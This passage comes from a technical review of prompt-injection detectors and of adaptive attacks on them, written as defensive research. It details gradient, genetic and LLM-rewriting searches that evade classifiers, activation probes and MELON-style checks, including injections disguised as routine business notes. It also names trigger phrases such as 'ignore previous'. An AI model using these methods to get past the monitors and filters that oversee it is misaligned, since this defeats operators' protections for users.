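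Whatever the exact value, attacks with scores this close to zero would not look uncertain, so an operator who sends only uncertain cases to a person would not send these. A standard calibration check can also miss the problem, because it compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies across all inputs, and benign documents far outnumbered attacks in this test. For the larger Prompt Guard 2 on harmful injections, the calibration error was 0.06 over all inputs and 0.91 over the attacks alone.

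Many of the missed injections worked. Biswas asked two small open models to summarize the 210 documents with injections, and about 41% of the injections succeeded on one model and 43% on the other. The share of injections that both evaded the detector and succeeded was 23% to 29% for the two larger detectors and 40% to 42% for the smaller Prompt Guard 2. For the larger detectors, missed injections succeeded about as often as caught ones. In the email contest described earlier, by contrast, flagged submissions were much more likely to work than undetected ones.

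### Wording and context

To find out why the detectors missed so many indirect injections, Biswas separately varied the instruction's wording (harmful or benign) and its placement (alone or inside a document), and otherwise kept the instructions and documents the same. The table gives the average attack scores.

| Detector | Benign wording, alone | Benign wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
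|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

An instruction to the model is normal in a user's prompt but suspicious at the end of someone else's email. A detector that distinguished these cases would give instructions higher scores when they appear inside documents. Instead, their scores inside documents were lower in five of the six comparisons, and in the sixth they rose only from 0.001 to 0.005.

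The larger Prompt Guard 2 model reacted mainly to harmful wording. Biswas concludes that the detectors in general respond to harmful content, but this doesn't fit ProtectAI, which scored benign instructions more than twice as high as harmful ones when the instructions stood alone. ProtectAI seems to react to some other feature of the wording, and a surrounding document suppresses that reaction.

Embedding an instruction in a document also makes the input longer, so length might have explained the drop. To test this, Biswas surrounded the same benign-worded instructions with up to 600 characters of either coherent text or neutral padding. At 600 characters, ProtectAI's average score was 0.007 in coherent text and 0.600 in padding. The instructions and length were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model's scores stayed near zero with both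 kinds of filler.

The padding may have raised the score by itself. Scoring the padding without any instruction would show how much of the 0.600 came from the instruction. Biswas calls the two-by-two experiment exploratory because he designed it after seeing the main results. He reports its averages without intervals or a sample size. The experiment is good evidence that these detectors respond to surrounding text, but weaker evidence about which features they use.

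### Disputed labels and short documents

Whether a missed behavior override counts as an error depends on the definition of an attack. "Translate the reply into French" is a legitimate request when it comes from the user, but an injection when a stranger puts it in an email. Prompt Guard 2 and ProtectAI receive only the text, not who wrote it or what the user asked for. Under Meta's narrow definition, a polite request like this may not be malicious.

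An earlier version of Biswas's test used all of BIPIA's attack categories, including requests to recommend a book or summarize a report, and the detectors gave about the same scores to documents with and without injected instructions. He removed categories like these because a detector is arguably right to let such requests through. The behavior overrides he kept are more disruptive, but they include translation requests, which are not obviously different in kind from requests for a summary. His false-negative rates are therefore a fair measure of how often the detectors miss third-party instructions, but a less certain measure of how often Prompt Guard 2 fails at the task Meta trained it for.

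All the indirect injections also came from one benchmark and appeared at the end of the document. The texts were short, with a median length of 19 tokens and a maximum of 206 in a check of 250 inputs. The detectors' 512-token limit therefore cannot explain why they missed instructions. Because the texts were so short, the test provides little evidence of how the detectors would perform on a long email thread or a full web page.

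### Obfuscation and unfamiliar text

PIDS-Bench covers a wider range of text. Shire and Kim ran ProtectAI and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model at the default threshold of 0.5. They compared them with detectors they trained themselves, including one that uses the same encoder as ProtectAI. Some results below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect detector. The last column shows averages over five training runs.

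| Test | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Shire and Kim's DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set, F1 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Obfuscated attacks caught | 91% | 32% | 99% |
| Medical, legal, financial and code text, F1 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Benign text about security and AI, flagged | 22% | 15% | 38% |
| Reformatted benign text, flagged | 45% | 33% | 81% |

Shire and Kim trained their own detector on data from the same benchmark, which gives it an advantage in the first rows. They also caution against ranking detectors across groups, because the thresholds were set differently.

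The obfuscated attacks replace letters with digits or lookalike characters, or insert invisible ones. These changes had little effect on detection rates. ProtectAI caught 86% of ordinary attacks and 91% of obfuscated ones, while Prompt Guard 2 caught 37% and 32%. However, the obfuscated set contains only 405 attacks, and Shire and Kim included the same kinds of alteration in their training data. The results don't show how well a detector would catch attacks altered in new ways.

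Changing the subject matter had a larger effect on Prompt Guard 2, whose F1 score fell from 0.54 to 0.19. Half the texts in this test are attacks, so if the detector raised few false alarms, it caught only about one in ten attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote all of these attacks using each field's vocabulary, and people might write them differently.

An overall score may not show whether a detector has started to miss more attacks or to flag more benign text. Shire and Kim's smallest neural detector, DistilBERT, caught at least 99% of attacks in medical, legal and financial text but only 44% in code. It also flagged about 25% of benign legal passages, though this rate varied widely between training runs.

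### Over-defense and NotInject

Over-defense is the tendency to flag benign text because it resembles an attack. For example, an email correcting a meeting time might ask the reader to ignore the previous message, and "ignore" and "previous" are both common in injections. NotInject tests for this with 339 benign prompts that deliberately include such trigger words, so every alarm is a false positive.

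At Biswas's thresholds, ProtectAI wrongly flagged 46% of NotInject, the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 19%, and the smaller one 13%. These rates depend heavily on the threshold. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *prompt guard* lists a false-positive rate of 3% on NotInject for Prompt Guard 2 at its native threshold. The same page gives an F1 score of 0.24 on deepset's injections, so the detector presumably missed most of those attacks. An operator can avoid most of these false alarms by accepting many more missed attacks.

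NotInject consists of prompts that a language model wrote around trigger words, and Shire and Kim report that its creators thought it might underestimate over-defense on realistic text. Shire and Kim built their own set of 1,472 benign prompts, taking 872 about security, instructions and AI from public collections and writing the other 600 to resemble attacks. ProtectAI flagged 8% of the public prompts and 41% of the ones they wrote, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 10% and 22%. Another public detector, DeBERTa-PI, flagged about 80% of the whole set.

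Vocabulary partly explains the false alarms. A simple list of keywords and patterns caught only 3.5% of attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 23% of the difficult benign prompts. Shire and Kim also inspected the word weights in a simple statistical detector, where "disregard", "system" and "instructions" counted strongly toward an attack. This detector gave a score of 0.717 to a prompt that asked why it is risky to tell a legal research tool to disregard its system prompt. Grammar also matters, as Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector flagged 59% of the public prompts that contained constructions such as "act as a" and 25% of those that did not.

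Formatting increased the false positive rate. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector flagged 72% of benign prompts wrapped in a data format, 80% of those padded with other text and 92% of those preceded by an official-looking instruction. The rate for padded prompts supports the suspicion that Biswas's padding contributed to the ProtectAI detector's high scores, since the two detectors share an encoder.

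Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. The DeBERTa detector scored about a third of the difficult benign prompts at 0.9 or higher, so its false alarms were as confident as the misses Biswas found. Even with the threshold chosen to minimize false alarms while keeping F1 at 0.95 or higher, it flagged an average of 23% of the public prompts.

Additional training substantially reduced false alarms only on prompts similar to the new training examples. Shire and Kim retrained the detector with 419 extra benign prompts they had written using security-related language. The share of their own test prompts that it flagged fell from 48% to 0.1%, but the share of public prompts fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. Using 100, 200 or 300 extra prompts gave similar results on the public set. They did not try adding prompts that resembled the public ones, which might work better. PIGuard's training method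 is different, but this result suggests that a good score on NotInject alone would not establish a low false-alarm rate on ordinary text.

These benign prompts are all difficult by design, so the percentages do not predict how much of a company's normal email a detector would block. PIDS-Bench also contains only single messages in English. Two annotators agreed on 199 of 200 sampled prompts, so the benign labels look reliable, although both annotators were part of the project.

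The attacks in these comparisons were not adapted to the detector's scores. Biswas's paraphrasing experiment, described earlier, shows that such results can poorly predict how a detector will perform against an attacker who uses its scores to choose wording.

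## Experiments with full access to the detector

Biswas's paraphrasing program selected wordings using only the detector's score, so they often no longer worked on the target model. An attacker who has the weights of both models can search for text that works against both. Researchers who test a detector this way give the attacker every advantage to find out how badly the detector can fail.

### Combining the two objectives

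The search needs a loss for each model. For a text *S*, the target-model loss is the same as in GCG, the negative log-probability of the output the attacker wants. The detector loss is −log(1 − *p*(S)), where *p*(S) is the detector's score, so it shrinks toward zero as the text looks more benign. Most programs minimize a weighted sum:

L(S) = (1 − w) · L_target(S) + w · L_detector(S)

This is the formula for a gradient search with a fluency term, except that the detector replaces perplexity. The program optimizes only against the target model at *w* = 0 and only against the detector at *w* = 1.

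The attacker's real aim is slightly different. A detector that blocks at a threshold *t* treats a score just below *t* the same as a score of zero, so the attacker wants to

minimize L_target(S) subject to p(S) < t

The weighted sum is easier to search because the program can improve it even while the detector blocks every candidate. However, it can select a different candidate than the threshold version would.

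Suppose an attacker has three versions of the gardening club's tulip request, and the detector blocks at a score of 0.5. The numbers below are invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, the program maximizes (1 − w) × target success − w × detector score instead of using logarithms.

| Version | Target success | Detector score | Value at w = 0.2 | Value at w = 0.36 | Value at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
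| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | **0.560** | 0.288 | 0.050 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.380 | 0.284 | **0.200** |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.480 | **0.304** | 0.150 |

C is the attacker's best choice, since the detector blocks A, and B works less often. C has a higher value than A when 0.7 − 1.1*w* > 0.9 − 1.7*w*, or *w* > 1/3, and a higher value than B when 0.7 − 1.1*w* > 0.5 − 0.6*w*, or *w* < 0.4. With a smaller weight, the program picks A, which never reaches the model, and with a larger one it picks B, which passes the detector easily but works only half the time.

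With logarithmic losses, weights from about 0.19 to 0.45 would select C. The same weight can therefore have different effects in studies that scale their losses differently.

The three versions form a Pareto front. A candidate is on the front if no other candidate is at least as good on both measures and better on one. A fourth version with a success of 0.6 and a score of 0.45 would be off the front because C beats it on both.

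A weighted sum can miss some points on the front. If C's success were 0.65, C would still be the best version that passes, but the search would not select it at any weight. The attacker can avoid this by saving every candidate from the search and picking the most effective one that passes the detector. A failed search with a single weight is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust.

### A fine-tuned detector in front of an agent

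Zhan and colleagues attacked the ProtectAI detector at its default threshold of 0.5, using the same two agents and 100 injections as in their test of the perplexity filter. For each injection, the program took up to 500 steps to search for a 20-token string to place beside it. The string had to both make the agent start using the attacker's tool and make the detector classify the whole tool response as benign.

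ProtectAI splits text into tokens differently from the two agents, so a gradient for one model doesn't correspond to the tokens of the other. The program therefore alternated between lowering the target-model loss and lowering the detector loss, one step at a time. This avoids choosing a weight between the two losses, but each step can undo part of the previous one.

ProtectAI flagged 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of those revised by the search on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent. With the detector in place, the revised injections succeeded in more than half of the cases on both agents, counting any flagged injection as a failure.

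With no defense, the original injections had succeeded in only 9% of cases on the Llama agent, so the added string both defeated the detector and made the injections much more effective on the model. On the Vicuna agent, the original rate was already 56%.

Zhan and colleagues also used each agent's own model as a judge of whether the tool response contained an injection. Here the tokens did match, so the program could minimize a true weighted sum, with equal weights. The judge flagged 34% of the original injections on the Vicuna agent and 72% on the Llama agent, but almost none of the revised ones. The researchers concluded that the injections already evaded the judge well and that a stronger attack would need to improve the effect on the agent.

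The study tested each defense separately, so these results do not show whether the strings would get past other defenses or whether stacked detectors would fail together. The searches against ProtectAI and the judge had no fluency term, so a perplexity filter would probably catch many of the strings.

### A search that found no passing string

The clearest reported failure of a joint search comes from Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*. They studied an AI agent that examines unknown programs by reading code that a decompiler recovers from the compiled file. An attacker can put text in the program that makes the agent describe a different program.

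Their detector passes the decompiler's output through a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and classifies the result with a small neural network. They trained and tested it on text from 140 programs. It caught every attack in the test set, with a precision of 83%, but the reported scores suggest the set contained only about five attacks.

The attack used a genetic search, which keeps a population of strings, combines and alters the best ones, and scores the results. The search needs the detector's score and the target model's output probabilities but no gradients. Crawford and McClure weighted only the target-model term, so at a weight of 0 only the detector's score counts. They tried weights of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, equivalent to *w* = 1, 0.75, 0.6 and 0.5 in the formula above. None of the four weights produced a string that got past the detector when it read the list of text strings extracted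 from the program.

The failure at a weight of 0 is the most informative because that search didn't have to influence the target model, so a conflict between the two objectives can't explain it. Either the search was too weak, or the detector flagged the injection because of something in it that the search could not change.

The injection's rigid format is a plausible explanation. It imitates the markers that separate turns in a conversation, and it includes the code of the program the agent is supposed to describe. In the original attack, the search could revise only the sentences around these parts. Later runs that could also change the markers found injections that passed the detector and deceived the agent for all 20 test programs. When the detector read the decompiled functions instead of the list of strings, the search succeeded for 13 of the 20.

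The paper does not settle the matter, however, because it leaves two discrepancies unexplained. Its formula for the failed search already treats the markers as adjustable. It also reports elsewhere that the search failed on 2 of 16 programs, apparently under the same conditions in which the search succeeded on all 20.

A simpler experiment gives indirect evidence about the format. Crawford and McClure replaced the brackets in the markers with another kind, without any further search. The detector still flagged all 20 lists of strings, so it was not relying on the brackets alone, although it may have recognized the overall layout. The change also reduced the attack's success against Qwen3-8B from 20 programs to 8, so the format that might help the detector catch the injection also helps the injection work, at least on this model.

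The result of 13 out of 20 on decompiled functions is less impressive than it looks, because the detector was already weak on them. Before anyone tried to evade it, it had flagged only 15 of the 24 functions containing the original injections. In another run, the search could also choose which program to imitate, and it succeeded on 13 of 16 programs. For the other three, it found text that passed the detector but did not deceive the agent, so evading the detector was again the easier objective.

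In another experiment, the injection reached the agent but did not appear in the output that the detector read, and the attack succeeded for 18 of 20 programs. A more accurate classifier would not have helped, because a detector has to read the same text as the model it protects.

### Probes under attack

One might expect a probe to be harder to fool than a text classifier because it reads the target model's activations. To fool it, the attacker has to change those activations while still getting the model to carry out the injection.

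Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, ran an experiment to choose which layer to probe. They took cases in which Qwen3-4B had followed an injection and replaced its activations at one layer with the average from cases in which it had not. Replacing activations in the first half of the network rarely changed the outcome, but replacing them at layer 24 of 36 reversed it in about 90% of cases. They then trained their probe, a linear classifier, on the activations at that layer.

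The probe did very well on a fixed attack set. It distinguished attacks from benign questions that used vocabulary typical of injections with an area under the ROC curve of 0.993, compared with 0.709 for a text classifier from Protect AI. It also caught every attack in which digits replaced letters, whereas a probe at the first layer caught 13%.

Wen and colleagues then used GCG to find a suffix that lowered the probe's score while the model still followed the injection. At a threshold that allowed 5% false positives, the share of attacks the probe caught fell from 1.00 to 0.48. The text classifier's share fell only from 0.625 to 0.600. These fractions would fit a test with 40 attacks, in which case the text classifier missed one more than before.

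The second comparison tests whether evading one detector also evades another, and mostly it did not. The result is weak evidence of the text classifier's robustness, because the search never used that classifier's score. When Zhan and colleagues searched against a Protect AI detector, its detection rate fell to 10% or less. Running both of Wen's detectors would have caught at least 60% of the attacks with this suffix, but an attacker who knew about both could add a third term to the loss.

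A stronger search might push the probe's rate below 0.48. The attack had to find one suffix that worked for many injections, which is harder than tailoring a string to each one. GCG also worked poorly in this setting. In a separate test, a suffix meant only to increase obedience reduced it from 28% to 10%. Wen and colleagues state that the suffix aimed at the probe preserved obedience, but they report no success rate for it, so the joint success rate is unknown.

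In the jailbreak paper *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) attacked four more detectors that use a model's internal signals, plus their own detector, MTK. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a sample of benign prompts, and for each detector they added a separate evasion loss to GCG. The table gives their estimates of joint success.

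| Detector | Llama2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| SaP | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| HSF | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| GradSafe | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| MTK | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The attack on SaP comes close to the threshold version of the objective. SaP defines a region of activations that it classifies as safe, and the evasion loss is zero inside that region, so once a prompt is there, the search only has to optimize for the jailbreak. SaP caught none of the resulting prompts on either model. The detector weights in these attacks were only 0.05 or 0.1, which again shows how much the right weight depends on the scale of the losses.

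MTK held up much better. At every layer, it ranks a prompt's nearest benign examples among a collection of benign and harmful ones and looks for unusual changes in this ranking between layers. A ranking has no gradient, so the attack had to use distances between activations as a substitute. MTK's better result may therefore be partly because the substitute guided the search poorly.

The joint success figures are also estimates. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the jailbreak success rate by the share of prompts that the detector missed, instead of counting the prompts that both succeeded and went undetected. The choice of method hardly matters where the detector missed nearly everything. For MTK on Llama2-7B, however, a success rate of 0.72 and a detection rate of 0.76 are compatible with any joint rate from 0 to 0.24. The researchers also chose the weight with the highest jailbreak success,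 and another weight might have given a higher joint rate.

### Detectors that require two signals

Some detectors block an input only when two separate scores are high. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that aims to block only injections the target model would obey, since blocking the others stops the user's task for no benefit.

BASIS uses attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one. For each attention head, a component that computes one set of these weights, BASIS calculates

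ρ = attention to instructions / (attention to instructions + attention to data)

at the last token of the input. The instructions are the developer's, and the data is the untrusted text. A presence probe uses these ratios to estimate whether the data contains an injection, and a compliance probe estimates whether the model would follow it. BASIS rejects the input only if both scores exceed their thresholds.

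Qin and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on one model, Qwen3-8B, with one task and one set of developer instructions. They aimed both GCG and a genetic search at each of the two probes. Each of these attacks has 50 samples, compared with 500 for the fixed attack set.

| Attack | Success without BASIS | Successful attacks that BASIS blocks | Success with BASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | 10% | 94% | 0.6% |
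| GCG against compliance probe | 90% | 73.3% | 24% |
| Genetic search against compliance probe | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GCG against presence probe | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Genetic search against presence probe | 98% | 100% | 0% |

In the worst case, 12 of 50 attacks (24%) got past BASIS and worked. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 37%. The rate rose from 0.6% to 24% because the search made the injections far more effective on the model and also helped them avoid the probe. If BASIS had still blocked 94% of the attacks that worked on the model, the final rate would have been 5.4%.

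Requiring two high scores reduces false alarms, but an attacker then has to lower only one of them. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) exploited this in JBShield, a jailbreak detector that flags a prompt only if it finds strong signals of both harmful content and a jailbreak technique. Its designers had reported no successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, even from a version of GCG adapted to the detector.

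Derya and Sunar found that straightforward changes to GCG did not reliably get past JBShield either. They then built a search that suppressed the model's tendency to refuse and lowered the harmful-content signal. The jailbreak signal stayed high, but the detector needed both signals to flag a prompt. The attack succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five configurations, and 53.4% in the strongest.

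This history is a reason to be cautious about the three zeros in the BASIS table. JBShield also had a rate of zero until somebody designed a better attack, and nobody knows whether a better search could lower the presence probe's score.

Derya and Sunar propose a replacement that measures a prompt's alignment with the model's refusal signal at several layers and token positions. A jailbreak has to suppress refusal, but to evade this detector it also has to keep the pattern of an ordinary harmless prompt. Their best attack with full knowledge of the detector succeeded only 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation.

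That result is promising, but as with MTK, the attack came from the people who designed the defense. The protection may also be weaker against injections, because many of them contain no request that the model would refuse.

### Worst cases and ordinary attackers

Full-access tests give a minimum for how badly a detector can fail. Finding a string that passes the detector and works on the target model proves that such strings exist, but a failed search may have missed them, so a later attack can only raise this minimum.

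An ordinary attacker is more likely to lack information than computing power. Each string in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues took about 30 minutes on a single data-center GPU. But the researchers optimized every string for one test case, and they knew the agent's weights, its full prompt and the user's request. Someone who plants an injection on a web page usually knows none of these.

The surrounding text can greatly affect an attack's success, even when the attacker has full access to the detector. Zhan and colleagues repeated part of their study on 16 cases from AgentDojo, where the context averaged about 3,800 tokens instead of 1,000. The joint search against the Llama-based judge succeeded in only 5 cases, while plain GCG with no defense succeeded in 9. The researchers suspect that the longer contexts made the strings harder to optimize.

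Attacks that need several actions are also harder. The search controlled only the agent's first response to the injected text. On the Vicuna agent, averaged over all the defenses in the study, the adapted attacks succeeded 90% of the time when they needed one harmful action and 68% of the time when the agent had to retrieve private data and then send it. Most strings worked best against the defense they had been built for.

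Many real attackers can compute a public detector's gradients exactly but have to use an open model in place of the real target. For them, the fall in ProtectAI's detection rate from 61% to between 1% and 10% is a more relevant warning than the joint success rate, because only the joint rate depends on the agent behaving exactly as it did during the search. Even the detection result somewhat overstates the attacker's chances, since the detector scored the entire tool response and the search had access to all of it.

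## Experiments that rewrite injections using scores and replies

An attacker without the target model's weights cannot compute gradients, but can have a language model rewrite the injection, using the target's replies to guide each revision. This method therefore also works on closed commercial models.

### The rewriting loop

Nasr and colleagues describe many successful attacks as a loop of four steps: propose, score, select and update. In their rewriting program, a language model called the mutator reads some earlier attempts and their results, then proposes a new injection. The program tries the injection, and a second model, the critic, gives the attempt a numerical score and written comments. The program stores promising attempts in a database and puts several of them in the mutator's next prompt. The mutator stays the same throughout, and only its prompt changes. An early program of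 this kind, *Maatphor* (2023), generated variants of a known injection and judged from the target model's output whether each one had worked.

Suppose the assistant's summary of the gardening club's message lacks the compliment to tulips. If the detector blocked the message, the mutator should make the request sound less like a command. If the message got through and the assistant ignored the request, the mutator should make it clearer or give a better reason for it. These changes are nearly opposite, and the summary alone is not enough to determine which one is needed.

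A gradient search needs a penalty for improbable text because it picks tokens from the whole vocabulary by their effect on the loss. A mutator writes by sampling from its own predictions, so improbable strings rarely come up in the first place. If the mutator writes a particular string with probability *q* in any one draft, then

P(the string appears among N drafts) ≤ N · q

A string of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 1,000 under the mutator has *q* = 1,000⁻²⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁰. The chance of producing it in 800 drafts is less than 10⁻⁵⁷, so the program would almost certainly not find it, however strongly the scoring step favored it.

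This calculation treats *q* as fixed, although the mutator's prompt changes from round to round. If an odd text scores well and enters the prompt, the mutator may imitate it, and an attacker can also ask for encodings or unusual characters. The method therefore produces fluent text by default but doesn't guarantee it. Some injections must also include an exact account number or web address, and a perplexity filter with a short window might flag that part, though it would probably flag a genuine invoice for the same reason.

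### A search with up to 800 queries

Nasr and colleagues ran their search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, each combining a user's request with an injected task. The program could make up to 800 queries per scenario. After each attempt, the detector returned its confidence score and whether it had flagged the text. The table gives the results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Utility is the share of the users' own tasks that the agent completed.

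| Defense | Attack success | Median queries | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 39% |

These joint success rates are the share of scenarios in which the agent carried out the injected task with the detector in place. Prompt Guard stopped the search in about 5 of the 80 scenarios and otherwise only added a few queries. The same search succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector and against Model Armor, a proprietary Google product.

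The medians leave out the scenarios in which the search failed. This makes little difference for Prompt Guard, but the search failed against PIGuard in about 23 of the 80 scenarios. Counting each of those as needing more than 800 queries would put the median over all 80 at about the 70th percentile of the successful searches, which would be higher than 46.

PIGuard offered the most resistance, but it cut the number of user tasks the agent completed by about half. Part of the resistance may come from how much text PIGuard blocks, hostile or not, because an agent that never receives a document can't obey an injection in it or use it for the user's task.

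Rewriting takes far fewer queries than gradient search. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG typically takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in all, to produce one 20-token suffix. These counts somewhat overstate the difference in computation, because each GCG query only scores a short output, while a rewriting query may require a complete run of the agent plus calls to the mutator and the critic. Still, a person could make the median of 21 attempts by hand.

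An attacker can run a public detector locally to get its score and flag, but needs some way to query a closed detector for the same feedback. The attacker also needs to know whether the agent carried out the injected task, which probably means building a replica of the agent and testing injections on it.

Many of the successful texts resemble routine business notes. One type presents the attacker's action as a bookkeeping step that company policy requires whenever someone performs the task the user requested. Such a note contains nothing obviously harmful and no instruction to abandon the user's request, and a real company might send a very similar one. Nasr and colleagues argue that a detector could not flag these notes, especially out of context, without also flagging far more benign text. They also report that their attacks got past several detectors used together.

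An automatic search may find injections that the scoring program marks as successful even though they fail against the agent. Nasr and colleagues manually checked every successful attack to rule this out.

The search also defeated MELON, which compares the agent's tool calls across two runs instead of judging wording. The second run replaces the user's request with a neutral one to summarize the tool outputs. If the agent makes any of the same tool calls in both runs, MELON flags an injection in the tool outputs. The search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B without any information about this design, because some of its texts happened to trigger the attacker's tool call only in the first run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the mutator a full description of MELON, it soon wrote injections intended to make the agent behave differently in the two runs, and success rose to 95%.

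### A search that observes only successes

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that needs fewer resources and assumes much less about what the attacker can observe. The attacker can place text in one or more documents that the agent will read, but does not know the user's request or which defense is running. The only feedback is how often the injection works. For example, an attacker who redirects payments to their own account can count only the payments that arrive.

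For an injection *x* and a set *C* of user requests that all cause the agent to read the same document, the score is

S(x) = number of requests in C for which the agent carries out the injected task

Counting successes over several requests favors injections that work reliably, which a single trial can't distinguish from ones that succeed by luck. It also fits the situation of an attacker who plants one text and waits for whichever users encounter it.

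The search starts with AgentDojo's handwritten injection and texts from two earlier attack programs. In each round, a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives the five best attempts so far with their scores. It diagnoses why each one succeeded or failed and what kind of defense might be present, then writes one new injection based on that diagnosis. If recent changes have not helped, it has to switch strategy. After six rounds, the program returns the best new text. The agent runs each candidate with every request in *C*, so the search uses well over six queries in total.

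Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses. Two change the prompt. "Reminder" puts a warning before each tool output, and spotlighting marks the output with delimiters. Four are filters. Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and ProtectAI score each sentence of the tool output and remove those they flag, while DataFilter is a language model that returns the output without the injected instructions. The last four are system-level designs, which limit what the agent can do.

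The table shows results for a GPT-4o-mini agent on 389 attack cases in banking, workplace chat and travel. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's handwritten injection.

| Defense | Kind | Fixed attack | AutoDojo | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Prompt | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
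| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | System | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | System | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | System | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | System | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

PIGuard stopped the handwritten injection every time, but more than a quarter of the rewritten injections succeeded against it. Rewriting also more than doubled the attack's success rate against ProtectAI and DataFilter. Testing only the handwritten injection would have made PIGuard look as effective as CaMeL.

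Prompt Guard 2 barely affected even the fixed attack, although Meta reported that it prevented 81.2% of attacks on AgentDojo. Meta set the detector's threshold based on how much usefulness the agent lost, while Ma and colleagues scored each sentence separately, without the surrounding context. Either difference might explain the gap, so how an operator sets up a detector may matter as much as which detector they use.

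In several rows, the rewritten injections did worse than the fixed attack. Ma and colleagues explain that a blunt command works best on an agent whose defense does not stop it. They also did not let the program return any of its starting texts, because they wanted to measure what rewriting adds. A real attacker could use whichever text worked better, so they would succeed at least as often as the higher of the two figures in each row.

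Success rates varied widely with the target model. With PIGuard in place, rewritten injections succeeded in 4.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5, where only 1.8% succeeded even without a defense. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model, the handwritten injection succeeded less than 10% of the time without a defense and never with PIGuard, but rewritten injections succeeded in 8.2% of cases despite PIGuard. PIGuard also cut the agent's utility from 89.5% to 54.4%.

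These figures are much lower than the 71% that Nasr and colleagues obtained against PIGuard. Their search had a larger budget and more feedback, targeted a different model, and could tailor each injection to a single scenario, whereas AutoDojo's injections had to work for many requests.

### Filters and system-level designs

The system-level designs in this comparison mostly don't depend on recognizing an injection. In CaMeL, one language model writes a program from the user's request alone, and another extracts information from untrusted text but cannot call tools. Before allowing a tool call, CaMeL checks where each argument came from. ROPE similarly blocks a call when a sensitive value, such as a payee's account number, comes from untrusted content. Rewriting an email to be more convincing doesn't change where the account number came from, so it helps the attacker little as long as the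 rules are right.

DRIFT is a partial exception. It plans the agent's actions from the user's request, but also has a language model judge whether instructions conflict with the user's task. An attacker can try to persuade that model. Rewriting the injections more than doubled their success rate on all five target models in the AgentDojo tests, though the rate never exceeded 9%. Progent uses a language model to write and update a list of permitted actions, but a fixed program enforces the list. Rewriting made little difference against Progent on GPT-4o-mini.

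The comparison has some weaknesses. To save money, Ma and colleagues ran the search against versions of Progent and DRIFT that used an open model for planning, and tested the resulting injections on versions that used GPT-4o. An attacker who searched directly against the GPT-4o versions might do better. Four of the six researchers also designed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable. Ma and colleagues report single estimates without confidence intervals and advise against reading much into small differences.

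System-level protection can also greatly reduce an agent's utility. CaMeL lowered the GPT-4o-mini agent's utility from 66.7% to 26.3%, a larger drop than any filter caused. Progent and ROPE lowered utility by at most 7 points in the AgentDojo tests on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Results were very different on AgentDyn, a second and more open-ended set of tasks. Ma and colleagues used its 560 attack cases in software development, shopping and everyday assistance. With no defense, the GPT-4o-mini agent had a utility of 46.7%. Progent reduced this to 6.7% and ProtectAI to 1.7%. ROPE kept utility at 43.3%, with an attack success rate of 2.9%. PIGuard let 14.8% of rewritten injections succeed and reduced utility to 25.0%. Except for ROPE, every defense that held attack success below 20% on this agent also removed a large part of its utility.

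### What evasion costs the attacker

Rewriting an injection to evade a detector can make it less effective on the target model, as it did in Biswas's paraphrasing test, described earlier. Nearly all of the 91 selected paraphrases got past Prompt Guard 2, but only 14 (15.4%) also worked on Qwen2.5-3B.

Whether the attacker gained anything depends on joint success before the rewriting. Of the original injections, a share of 0.593 evaded the detector and a share of 0.385 worked on the model. If the two outcomes were independent, joint success would have been

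0.593 × 0.385 ≈ 0.23

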